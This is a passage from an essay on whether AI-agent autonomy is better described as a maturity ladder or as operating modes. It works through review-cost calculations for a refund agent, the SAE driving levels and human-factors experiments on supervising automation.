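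A badly chosen repair job can corrupt other systems that use the data, so the company ruled out A4 and chose A3. A3 is acceptable because people can check the agent's output against the original records, each specialised agent reasons in only three or four steps, and the company can reverse the repairs. Zheng and colleagues say A2 would also work, with the agent recommending repairs and people carrying them out.

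The other system advises oilfield engineers, who have about 20,000 field reports to review each year. It searches reports and databases, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes. It rates C3 and could run at A3, but ExxonMobil keeps it at A2, where it only gives advice. There is no independent record to check its conclusions against, and interpreting them often takes an engineer's unwritten knowledge. The company can't undo a decision to install the wrong equipment down a well, and a mistake could injure people and damage expensive assets.

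Reversibility, verifiability and consequence explain the two permissions better than capability does. The data system has both the higher capability and the higher permission, which is consistent with a ladder, but raising the oilfield adviser to C4 would not make its conclusions verifiable or the installations reversible.

Zheng and colleagues expect that parts of the oilfield work may advance to A3 as checking tools improve for particular reversible tasks. The data system can drop to A2 if conditions change, with no need to reassess its capability. The paper leaves a wider evaluation of the framework to future work, so the two cases show how one company reasons about permissions, not whether its choices reduced accidents.

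### When a review is worth its cost

The same reasoning can be put in numbers. Suppose the refund agent makes a mistake with probability p, and each mistake costs the shop L. A clerk's review costs c and catches a mistake with probability d. The expected costs per refund are:

- without review: pL
- with review: c + p(1 − d)L

Review is cheaper when c + p(1 − d)L < pL, which simplifies to:

p × d × L > c

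The left side is the loss a review is expected to prevent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves a more general version of the rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. If a figure is correct with probability q, and a reviewed figure is still wrong with probability r, review is worthwhile when q < 1 − r − c/L. Setting q = 1 − p and r = p(1 − d) gives the refund rule.

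Suppose the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, clerks catch 80% of its mistakes, and each review costs $1 (three minutes of a clerk's time at $20 an hour). Assume also that the shop loses the whole amount when a refund is wrong.

| Error rate p | Loss prevented by reviewing a $50 refund | Loss prevented by reviewing a $1,500 refund | Amount above which review pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.80, so it runs alone | $24, so it needs approval | $62.50 |
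| 1% | $0.40, so it runs alone | $12, so it needs approval | $125 |
| 0.02% | $0.008, so it runs alone | $0.24, so it runs alone | $6,250 |

Halving the error rate changes neither mode. Cutting it a hundredfold lets the $1,500 refund run alone too.

The shop can also use the rule to decide when to switch modes. For a $50 refund, review saves money once the error rate p exceeds 2.5%. If fraud pushes p to 3% in December, the clerks should review $50 refunds until it falls back below 2.5%.

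These numbers depend on estimates that the shop may not have. Even after 30 refunds for disputed purchases without a mistake, the error rate could still be nearly 10%. At that rate, reviewing a $50 dispute prevents an expected loss of $3.80, so a cautious shop should send disputes to a clerk even though it doesn't send delivery fees. The shop also has to measure d, which falls if clerks stop paying attention. If they catch only 3% of mistakes, reviewing a $1,500 refund prevents an expected loss of $0.90 and no longer pays for itself. The refund would still be risky, so the shop would need to fix the review or find another safeguard.

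The formula leaves out some costs. Clerks sometimes reject correct refunds, and customers wait while their requests are in the queue. If the agent wrongly refuses a $50 refund, the shop may lose a customer who spends far more than that every year.

Mistakes can also spread. If the agent treats its own past refunds as precedents, one bad decision may lead to several more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this for an agent that takes a share a of its actions without review. With h for the expected harm of an unreviewed action and β for how strongly errors spread, the cost per action is:

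T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

When errors don't spread (β = 0), the shop should review every refund if the preventable loss h exceeds the review cost c, and none otherwise. When errors spread, reviewing only some refunds can be best. The $50 refund has a preventable loss of $0.80 and a review cost of $1, so without spreading errors the shop should review none of these refunds. With β at 1.5, the total cost is lowest when a, the share left unreviewed, is about 0.08, so the shop should review about 92% of them. The value of 1.5 is only illustrative, but a shop that ignores spreading errors could choose the wrong mode for most of its refunds.

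Many companies will prefer a simpler rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent consult a human when its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The shop wouldn't need to estimate how many mistakes its clerks catch, but the clerks would have to review every irreversible $5 refund, even if the review cost more than it could save. A single confidence threshold has a similar problem. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* points out that the best threshold varies with the cost of an error, the cost of a review and the skill of the reviewer.

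Whichever rule the shop uses, its clerks have limited time to review requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum review load per person. Once requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. If the shop instead raised the refund limit to shorten the queue, it would be basing the agent's permissions on the clerks' workload.

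### What a better agent changes

Both sides can find support in the refund example. As the agent improves, the refund amount above which review is worth its cost rises from $62.50 to $125 and eventually to $6,250. The agent therefore handles more refunds without review, which is the direction a ladder predicts. The approval stage also supplies the data for estimating p and d.

However, a defender of modes can point out that the same agent should handle the two refunds in different modes on the same day, and that halving its error rate would change neither mode. The $1,500 refund changes mode only once the error rate falls below about 0.083%, a 24-fold improvement. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,600 large refunds in a row without an error, or about two years at five a day.

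Better organisation can even be a reason to give an agent less autonomy. If the shop buys a tool that shows clerks the order, the photos and the customer's history on one screen, a review might cost $0.50 instead of $1. Reviewing a $50 refund, which prevents $0.80 of losses, would then be worthwhile. The agent should then handle fewer refunds alone, so a ladder that measures maturity by autonomy would rank the shop lower even though its operations have improved.

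A single autonomy level for "research agents" would also hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported that agents completing research tasks at the company by themselves succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* gives success rates for broader categories from the same research: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

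Whether a task needs human review also depends on how much a failure would cost. If reviewers catch 80% of failures, review is worthwhile when a failure costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a review for the serving code, or about six times as much for monitoring training runs. Both thresholds are low, so even the task with the highest success rate would often justify a check. The error rates differ by a factor of 3.6, while the two refunds differ in value by a factor of 30, so the stakes can easily matter more than the difference in skill. For example, a failed monitoring job might waste days of computing, while tests might catch bad serving code within minutes.

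OpenAI's figures also support the other side. From March to October, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. At that rate, a company might need to revise its modes several times a year. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If they have learned to delegate the tasks agents do well, that would explain some of the rise.

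### Direction and drift

Critics of modes can object that a list of settings doesn't show a company what to work on, while a ladder at least specifies the next safeguard to build. For example, the refund table doesn't show that the shop should build a reversal tool. If nobody thinks of one, the shop may go on approving large refunds indefinitely.

The review rule can supply some of that direction by showing how much money each improvement would save. With a clerk's approval, a $1,500 refund costs the shop an expected $7, made up of $1 for the review and $6 for the mistakes the clerk misses. Suppose the shop holds each payment for a day, and a bank check during that time lets it recover 97% of the money it would have lost. The loss from a mistake falls to $45. Review would then prevent only $0.72 of expected loss per refund, less than the $1 it costs, so the refund can run without approval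 at an expected cost of $0.90. The hold saves about $6 per large refund, before the cost of running it, without any improvement to the agent. But someone has to think of the hold before they can estimate its savings, and a good ladder may be the better checklist for finding such improvements.

The other worry is that permissions loosen over time because loosening them is convenient and nobody has a reason to tighten them again. Claude Code gives some support for this. When auto mode came out, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, developers had to turn it on with a command. It has since replaced Manual as the starting mode for most interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. When the agent asks permission to run a command, the user may be able to approve it and switch to auto mode in one answer. People who had chosen another starting mode keep it,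 but Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to change.

The looser setting may still be right, since a second model that checks risky actions may catch more than a user who approves everything without reading it. Anthropic has also tightened some defaults. Automated runs with no mode set now start in Manual, where some could previously start in auto. Sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for health data also start in Manual. But someone who never changed the settings now approves few of the agent's actions instead of most of them, without having gathered any evidence about their own work.

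Defenders of modes can reply that permissions should expire and that software should enforce them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a settings file that limits the company's own staff to the two restricted modes, so nobody can select full access in a hurry. Instructions in a chat are a weaker control. Claude Code treats "don't push" as a reason to block uploads of code, but it can lose that instruction when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic tells users who need a firm guarantee to write a rule that blocks the action in every mode.

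An expiry date ends permissions that nobody remembers to withdraw. The shop could let the agent issue refunds of up to $60 without review until 30 November. On that date, the software would send them back to the clerks unless a named manager had renewed the permission with new figures for p, d and c. Forgetting to renew would cost the shop fairly little. If it handles fifty $50 refunds a day, reviewing them costs $50 and prevents $40 of losses, a net cost of $10 for each day of delay. Forgetting to withdraw permission for $1,500 refunds would cost $23 for every refund issued without review.

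That comparison assumes the clerks are still there to take the work back. Renewal can also become a formality, especially if the manager has to keep staff costs down. The shop could have someone outside the refund team estimate p and d, and let the grant lapse if the estimates aren't ready in time.

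## Whether autonomy fits on one scale

A maturity ladder must rank any two ways of running an agent. This is easy when one agent does everything the other does and more, but harder when each does something the other leaves to a clerk.

### Rating four functions separately

In 2000, Sheridan, who co-invented the ten-level scale, published *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* with Parasuraman and Wickens. The paper divides automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own range, from fully manual to fully automatic.

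For a refund, acquiring information means collecting the order, the photos and the customer's history. Analysing it means judging whether the complaint is genuine. Deciding means choosing between a refund, a replacement and a refusal, and acting means sending the money. Suppose a shop rates each function 1 if the clerk does it, 2 if the clerk and the agent share it, and 3 if the agent does it. It is considering two agents:

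| Function | Investigator | Cashier |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 3 (agent collects the records) | 1 (clerk types in the facts) |
| Analysing it | 3 (agent estimates the chance of fraud) | 1 (clerk judges the complaint) |
| Deciding | 2 (agent recommends, clerk chooses) | 3 (agent applies the refund policy) |
| Acting | 1 (clerk sends the money) | 3 (agent sends the money) |

One agent clearly outranks another if it rates at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. Neither of these agents outranks the other in this way. The shop could add up the ratings, which gives the Investigator 9 and the Cashier 8. But if it counts acting double, because money leaves the shop when an agent acts, the Cashier ranks higher, by 11 to 10. The order depends on the weights, and the shop can't determine the weights from the ratings.

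Some familiar products also rank in a different order depending on which function is compared. A navigation app collects traffic reports and works out a route, but the driver does all the driving. Basic cruise control holds the speed the driver chose, but it doesn't monitor the road.

With three ratings and four functions, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible profiles and 3,240 pairs of different profiles. In 1,215 of those pairs, or 37.5%, the order is clear because one profile is rated no higher than the other on any function. For a single function, 6 of the 9 ways to pair two ratings have the first no higher than the second, so four functions give 6⁴ = 1,296 ways, and subtracting the 81 that pair a profile with itself leaves 1,215. With ten ratings per function, the share of pairs with a clear order falls to about 18%.

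Real systems aren't spread evenly over the possible profiles, though. If designers always automated the functions in sequence, from information to action, every system would fit on one ladder. Some systems do follow this order, since an agent that decides alone usually has to collect its own facts. The share of real systems that cross therefore has to be measured, and it could be well below 62.5%.

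Parasuraman and colleagues choose a design without an overall ranking. They compare designs first by their effects on people (mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill), then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors. The shop would ask, for example, whether a clerk who only types in facts for the Cashier will still notice a suspicious claim after a year. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley also sets a level for each function and lets it shift as needs change.

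### Adding dimensions beyond autonomy

Some frameworks rate autonomy alongside other properties. ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), developed under the lead of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rates robots and uncrewed vehicles on three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty, and independence from humans. An agent that refunds delivery fees unattended would score high on independence and low on the other two. If an agent instead helped a clerk investigate disputed purchases, and some customers tried to deceive it, it would score low on independence but high on mission complexity and environmental difficulty.

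*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality. Lassiter and Bent use five: autonomy, interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (staying consistent in memory, context and intent).

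A single number may not capture even one of these dimensions. Lassiter and Bent list a Tool Dexterity Index, which gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, −1 for misusing a tool and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that uses the best tool half the time and misuses one the other half scores 0. An agent that uses the best tool a third of the time and a worse one the rest of the time also scores 0, though a shop would much prefer this second agent for handling payments.

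These frameworks are a weaker objection to ladders than the four functions are. They show that a description of an agent needs more than its autonomy. A defender of ladders can accept this and still try to rank agents by independence alone when they do the same job in the same environment. But the Investigator and the Cashier do the same job in the same shop and have no clear order, because the clerk can be involved in several different ways.

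### The SAE driving levels

Several coding ladders copy SAE International's driving levels, which many people read as a route from ordinary cars to driverless ones. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, known as J3016, defines the levels. The 2021 edition rejects that reading, and the 2026 edition, published in September, gives the levels new labels.

| Level | 2021 label | What the machine does | The human's part in the 2026 label |
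|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No sustained driving | (label unchanged) |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steering or speed | Supervises constantly and intervenes when needed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steering and speed | Supervises constantly and intervenes when needed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | All the driving, under set conditions | Drives after an alert or an evident malfunction |
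| 4 | High driving automation | All the driving and the fallback, under set conditions | Need not drive to limit risk |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The same, wherever a typical human could drive | Need not drive |

#### Design intent

SAE International considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests to verify a level. Under the 2021 text, manufacturers assign a level according to the role they designed a feature to play. A feature designed for Level 5 therefore stays at Level 5 even if it meets one road it can't handle, and a Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. Koopman, by contrast, gives road testing its own mode.

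A car's level also specifies what the human should do. Someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still responsible for taking over, even though they can't. The level is useful for assigning duties, but it doesn't show whether anyone is performing them.

SAE's driving levels change only when designers give a feature a different role, so they are an awkward model for ladders that promote an agent on evidence. A shop can promote its agent after 3,000 clean refunds, but 3,000 clean trips wouldn't change a car's SAE level.

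In an interview published by SAE International, Barbara Wendling, the chair of the J3016 committee, gives an example of how a small difference in roles can change a car's level. A driverless car has to cross into the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked vehicle. It is a Level 3 car if someone in a control centre steers it past with a joystick, but a Level 4 car if that person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, even though the two cars might drive identically for the rest of the day.

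Wendling also rejects the popular "Level 2-Plus", because the driver either has to keep watching the road or doesn't. She calls the whole scheme a convention that could have been different. That is a reasonable defence of the categories, but a convention is not evidence that one category is an advance on another.

#### Nominal or ordinal

SAE International calls its levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, nominal rather than ordinal. A higher number doesn't mean that a system is better, more technically sophisticated or meant to be deployed later.

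Strictly speaking, "nominal" goes too far, because the levels have a consistent order. With the driving conditions held fixed, each step from Level 0 to Level 4 gives the machine another job and takes none away. It steers or controls speed, then does both, then does all the driving, then also handles the fallback. The same document even describes the distinctions between its levels as a "step-wise progression". The levels are therefore ordinal with respect to how much of the driving the machine does, and SAE's denial makes sense if it means that this order measures nothing else.

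Deployment has not followed the order of the levels. Mercedes-Benz, which has sold a Level 3 system, now plans to work on Level 2 features and then Level 4, according to UA.News' *Mercedes to focus on Level 2 and Level 4 systems*. Each level also doesn't necessarily build on the one below. In an interview reported in Auto.cz's *Autonomní řízení úrovně 5 je utopie, víme to od začátku, říká inženýr*, Gabriel Seiberth of the engineering company EDAG argues that Level 3 is a different system from Level 2, with different hardware, data and safety requirements.

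#### Two axes in one number

The order above holds only under fixed driving conditions, which real cars don't have. SAE International treats the machine's role and its operational design domain as independent, but combines them in one set of levels for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 through 4 must therefore include both its level and its domain.

The 2021 text uses an airport shuttle to illustrate the problem. Shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep out other traffic and the route never changes. A Level 3 car is at a lower level but uses more sophisticated technology, because driving on open roads, among other drivers and in bad weather, is a much harder technical problem.

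The refund shop could make the same mistake. An agent that refunds $5 delivery fees without human backup resembles the shuttle. An agent that investigates disputed purchases and hands the hardest ones to a clerk resembles the Level 3 car. If the shop ranks the agents by level alone, it may conclude that it should trust the delivery-fee agent with disputes instead.

Domains can also reflect business decisions. A company may keep its cars inside one city because expansion wouldn't pay, even if the cars could drive elsewhere. SAE allows a car that can drive throughout the United States to count as Level 5 even if legal restrictions keep it out of Canada and Mexico. Two cars with the same visible limits can therefore be at different levels if the reasons for those limits differ.

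#### The 2026 labels

The old labels for Levels 2 to 5 were "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full", which sound like increasing amounts of one thing. In the September 2026 edition, SAE International replaced them with short descriptions of when the human should supervise and when the human should drive. It made the change to help people understand how the levels differ, and it cautions that the labels are not the definitions. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) describes a longer shift in the same direction, from common technical terms to recognition of the human's roles.

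The new wording makes a level read more like an operating mode. An owner can learn from the new Level 3 label that they will have to drive after an alert, whereas "high driving automation" gives them little idea of what to do. The human's duties are also the same at Levels 1 and 2, and nearly the same at Levels 4 and 5, so someone who only wanted to know their duties would need fewer than six categories.

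The levels don't measure safety. SAE International states that its document defining the levels is not a safety standard, and a Level 2 car with an attentive driver could well be safer than a badly built Level 4 one.

### When one setting contains another

The best defence of ranking compares the actions each setting permits, without using weights or overall impressions. For each setting x, let P(x) be the set of actions the agent may take without asking. If P(x) is a proper subset of P(y), written P(x) ⊂ P(y), then y permits everything x permits and more, so y gives the agent more permission in an uncontroversial sense.

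For example, the shop could offer four settings:

| Setting | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read orders |
| 2 | Read orders and draft refunds |
| 3 | Read orders, draft refunds and issue refunds up to $20 |
| 4 | Read orders, draft refunds and issue refunds up to $50 |

Each setting includes all the permissions of the one above it in the table, so the numbers are ordinal. The shop doesn't need to decide whether drafting matters more than paying, because no setting trades one for the other. If an agent causes trouble at setting 4, moving it to setting 3 removes some of its permissions and adds none.

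Now suppose the shop considers two more settings, both of which let the agent read and draft. Under setting A, the agent may also issue refunds of up to $20 for any reason. Under setting B, it may also refund delivery fees of any amount, but nothing else.

| Request | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| $10 delivery fee | Issues it | Issues it |
| $15 broken mug | Issues it | Asks |
| $35 delivery fee | Asks | Issues it |

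Only setting A permits the mug refund, and only setting B permits the $35 delivery fee, so neither setting includes everything the other permits. The shop could define a setting below both, which permits only delivery fees up to $20, and a setting above both, which permits everything that either one does. There are two routes from the bottom setting to the top, one through A and one through B. Numbering A and B as levels 2 and 3 would invent an order between them.

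Comparing sets of permitted actions also shows why a single number can't always rank two agents by autonomy. Suppose one agent can refund up to $20 alone and another can refund any amount, but only with a clerk's approval. The first can do more without asking, while the second can do more once a clerk agrees, so their ranking depends on which set of permissions is compared.

A company can avoid crossed settings by offering only nested ones, and within one workflow this may be a sensible simplification. But nested settings may not match the rule for when review is worthwhile. That rule sets different limits for different kinds of refund, depending on their error rates, and limits that vary by kind tend to cross. Nesting also can't rank settings from different workflows. For example, an agent that issues refunds and an agent that changes delivery addresses have different permissions, and neither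 set contains the other.

More permission doesn't always mean more risk. If the shop lets the agent cancel its own payments within a day, the set of permitted actions grows, but the expected loss may fall. The sets also don't describe monitoring or fallback, and level numbers usually don't either.

### Testing for an autonomy level

If autonomy has levels, it should be possible to measure an agent's level. Feng and colleagues sketch a procedure for this, which they call an assisted evaluation. The tester chooses a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent passes, it is at L5, the observer level. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks with a user who can approve or reject actions, as at L4. If the agent still fails, the user gives feedback as a consultant, and so on down the levels. The user logs their involvement, and the agent's level is the one that matches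 the least help it needs to pass.

Suppose a refund agent produces these results, which are invented for illustration:

| User's help | Tasks passed | Level if this is the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | L5 |
| Approves or rejects actions | 84% | L4 |
| Gives feedback and direction | 93% | L3 |
| Shares the work | 98% | L2 |

The same agent is at L5 with a pass mark of 70%, L4 with 80%, L3 with 90%, and L2 with 95%. If a better model raises its unassisted score from 72% to 91%, the agent moves from L3 to L5 at a pass mark of 90%, even though its interface and its rules about when to ask stay the same.

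That looks like a measure of capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. They describe the unassisted round as an evaluation of the agent's "fully autonomous capabilities". An agent built to issue refunds with no human involvement is at L5 by their definition even if it gets half of them wrong, but with that error rate it would fail the L5 test at any reasonable pass mark.

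A capable agent that has to ask before every payment causes a different problem. If the tester keeps that requirement, the agent stalls without a user and passes once someone approves its payments, so the test puts it at L4. If the tester removes the requirement, the agent passes alone and reaches L5. The sketch doesn't specify which version to run, so the level could reflect either the agent's design, as in the first case, or its ability, as in the second.

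Feng and colleagues do offer the procedure as an early idea, and they also say that an evaluation should measure how much involvement the agent requests. Requests are much closer to a design decision. A tester could run the agent as the shop will use it, count how often it asks for involvement, and report its success rate separately, whereas the pass mark combines the two. One agent might consult a person on 40 of 100 refunds and get 99 right, while another consults no one and gets 80 right.

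The procedure also fits poorly with its intended use. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that cap an agent's autonomy, so a developer would have to show that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. Passing with a consultant's help shows that the agent works well with a consultant, but not that it will wait for one. A tester could check the cap by withholding the user's answer and seeing whether the agent stops.

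SAE asks the designers, which better fits the idea that autonomy is a design decision but depends on the designers being honest. Wendling expects liability and competitors to expose a carmaker that sells a Level 2 feature as Level 3. A company that labels its own internal agents has no competitors to check the labels.

### Kaber's critique and the replies

Levels could still be useful for predicting how people will behave around a system. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that the human-factors researcher David Kaber questioned whether levels do predict this, in a paper that opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*.

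Frameworks built on human information processing, like the four functions, were among the frameworks Kaber criticized. They are based on the assumption that designers can anticipate the effects on the operator if they know which functions the machine performs, and how fully. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber suggests that these models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so their predictions don't match practice. Outcomes probably depend on more than information processing, and he wants research to move from artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face.

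In a later summary, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) calls for descriptions of how people respond to different levels, as a basis for more detailed design frameworks. He doesn't propose abandoning levels, and his example adds detail to SAE's 2014 levels. For Level 3, such a description might record both drivers' duty to respond to an alert and how long they take to respond after half an hour of reading.

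Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach he helped create. He argues that a trade-off model based on the degree of automation can meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplify it in some places and elaborate it in others. The degree of automation rises when the machine does more of a function or takes over a later one. This is a reason to weight the Cashier's work more heavily than the Investigator's, since the Cashier decides and acts. But setting those weights requires evidence that later functions affect people more, and of how much more.

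Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that the evidence is weak, and also doubt that level frameworks help designers at all. Their disagreement with Wickens matters to the shop. If the degree of automation predicts behaviour well, the shop can use published experiments to estimate how replacing the Investigator with the Cashier will affect its clerks. Otherwise, it will have to try both agents with its own clerks and count the mistakes the clerks miss.

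## What experiments show about people supervising automation

A level number carries information about supervision if each step up predictably speeds up routine work, reduces the clerks' workload and makes failures harder to recover from. But clerks may respond mostly to other things, such as how often the agent makes mistakes or how many requests they have already approved that day.

### More help, harder failures

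Endsley and Kaber tested intermediate levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Earlier research had mostly treated a task as either manual or automated, and the hope was that levels in between would keep people involved enough to notice and deal with problems. Endsley and Kaber defined ten levels by whether the human or the computer monitors the situation, generates options, selects one and carries it out. Students performed a simulated control task at different levels. The experiment measured their performance, workload and situation awareness, which is how well someone understands what a system is doing and what will happen next.

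*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including this one. For each experiment, the analysts ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated and checked whether the results came in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of versions is in the same order on both rankings, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 if as many pairs match as are reversed. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that three-quarters of the pairs are in the same order.

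| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | What happened as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | Better in 12, no clear change in 3, worse in 1 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, no clear change in 3, better in 1 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, no clear change in 4, higher in 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse in 5, no clear change in 4, better in 2 |

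On average, more automation helps while it works but does more harm when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Individual experiments vary a lot, and the average for workload isn't statistically significant. Endsley and Kaber's experiment only partly fits the pattern. As the analysts coded it, routine performance improved with automation (0.64) and recovery hardly changed (0.03), but workload (0.80) and situation awareness (0.60) both rose.

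Tau also shows only the direction of an effect, because the analysts counted any statistically significant difference the same way, whether it was half a second or half a minute. The shop needs to know the size of the effect to work out whether an agent saves money. Suppose an agent saves $50 a day in clerks' time, but each breakdown costs an extra $2,000 because the clerks are out of practice. The agent pays for itself only if it breaks down less than once every 40 days. If the extra cost is $200, it can break down as often as every four days. The meta-analysis gives the shop a reason to expect an extra cost, but doesn't show how large it would be.

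### Where the sharpest loss appears

The trade-off was strongest when the machine chose what to do. Six experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects or carries out actions. In these experiments, average tau rose to 0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for recovery. One explanation is that people understand a situation better when they have worked out the response themselves, so a clerk who decides every refund would still know the cases if the AI agent failed.

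Only two of the six experiments measured recovery, so the −0.90 is an average of two results. If it holds up, the relationship is closer to a threshold than a steady slope. The shop would lose little resilience by letting the agent estimate the chance of fraud, but could lose a lot by letting it pick the outcome. The analysts recommend keeping people involved in deciding and acting wherever recovery matters. They found no support for the popular advice that medium automation is best, since every increase seemed to add some risk.

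Research on driving also suggests a threshold. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), another meta-analysis, highly automated driving differs markedly from adaptive cruise control because the driver can turn to other tasks. Under partial automation, the driver has to keep watching the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found partial automation worsened drivers' workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

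The 2014 analysts could rank every version only because no experiment compared a pair like the Investigator and the Cashier. They doubt that anyone has measured, or can measure, the weights needed to rank such a pair. The threshold is a reason for the shop to worry more about the Cashier, but none of the experiments tested this.

### The challenge from control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Two of the four recruited military personnel, one for a task outside their expertise and the other for a futuristic task. The other two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

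As automation increased, routine performance improved for the pilots, got worse for the military personnel working outside their expertise, and did not clearly change in the other two experiments. The average tau for routine performance was 0.05 across these four experiments and 0.66 across the 12 with students. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured recovery from a breakdown, and it found no effect. Four experiments on four different tasks can't show that expertise removes the trade-off, but they give little support for applying the students' results to experts.

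Jamieson and Skraaning also cite practitioners who gave up on levels. Several airlines had written policies that defined cockpit automation as a rigid hierarchy. With experience, they concluded that no such hierarchy exists, because pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations. They rewrote their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suits the situation. A technical group of oil-drilling engineers discussed levels over five or six meetings, and when its speaker asked a 2014 workshop whether anyone found the concept useful, nobody did. The airlines' experience is good evidence that levels can be poor guidance for choosing settings, though none of these cases measured anyone's performance.

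Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using a manual version and three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. More automation had no clear effect on their workload or on how well they handled the failure. It improved their situation awareness, which the trade-off predicts would decline.

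### The replies

Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked realistic studies, but they don't consider this study a proper test. The procedure system kept working when the valve stuck, so the crews never had to manage without it. Software that helps people handle faults might well help more as it does more. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether a gain in normal conditions came with a loss in abnormal ones.

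They also object to the measure of situation awareness. It relied on operators' judgments of how important various readings were, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, ordinary differences between crews could hide a real effect. The operators also reported more trouble staying involved as the automation increased, which the trade-off predicts.

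Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. The stuck valve is a more useful test than Wickens and colleagues allow, because trouble often starts in the equipment or data that automation relies on, while the automation itself works as designed. If a carrier's tracking data marks lost parcels as delivered, the refund agent will apply its policy correctly and refuse the refunds. Clerks need to catch that kind of failure, but the meta-analysis provides little evidence about it, because its recovery results come from complete breakdowns. The objections about awareness and the number of crews are harder to answer. The operators' own reports deserve some weight, since experienced crews can adjust how they work to maintain results and may notice their margin for error shrinking before their performance drops.

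In Kaber's summary of the wider debate, other researchers disagree about what should replace levels. Endsley still finds levels useful, but as one factor alongside the interface and the way human and machine interact. Cummings sees no use for them in design beyond classifying systems. Naikar objects that levels describe who does what, but not who could do it if circumstances changed. This matters for the refund shop, where the fallback depends on whether clerks can still do the agent's work.

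A system's reliability may matter as much as its level of autonomy. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators know less about what is going on, and are less likely to be able to take over, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. Kaber describes how this could happen in driving. Assistance systems deal with minor hazards, so drivers get less practice, and their ability to handle moderate hazards may fade before the automation can handle them. If so, a step up the ladder could make driving more dangerous for a time, even if the highest level is safer than the lowest.

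The laboratory and field results suggest that when novices do fairly simple tasks and the automation breaks down completely, more automation tends to improve routine work but worsen recovery. Too few good experiments have tested experts in realistic settings to establish this trade-off or rule it out for them. Refund clerks are somewhere in between, because their task is simple but they may do it for years. Laboratory sessions also tend to include several failures, while a good agent might fail once in several weeks. People often miss a first failure and do better on later ones, so the experiments may underestimate how badly a clerk would cope with a rare one.

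### Approving an agent's actions one by one

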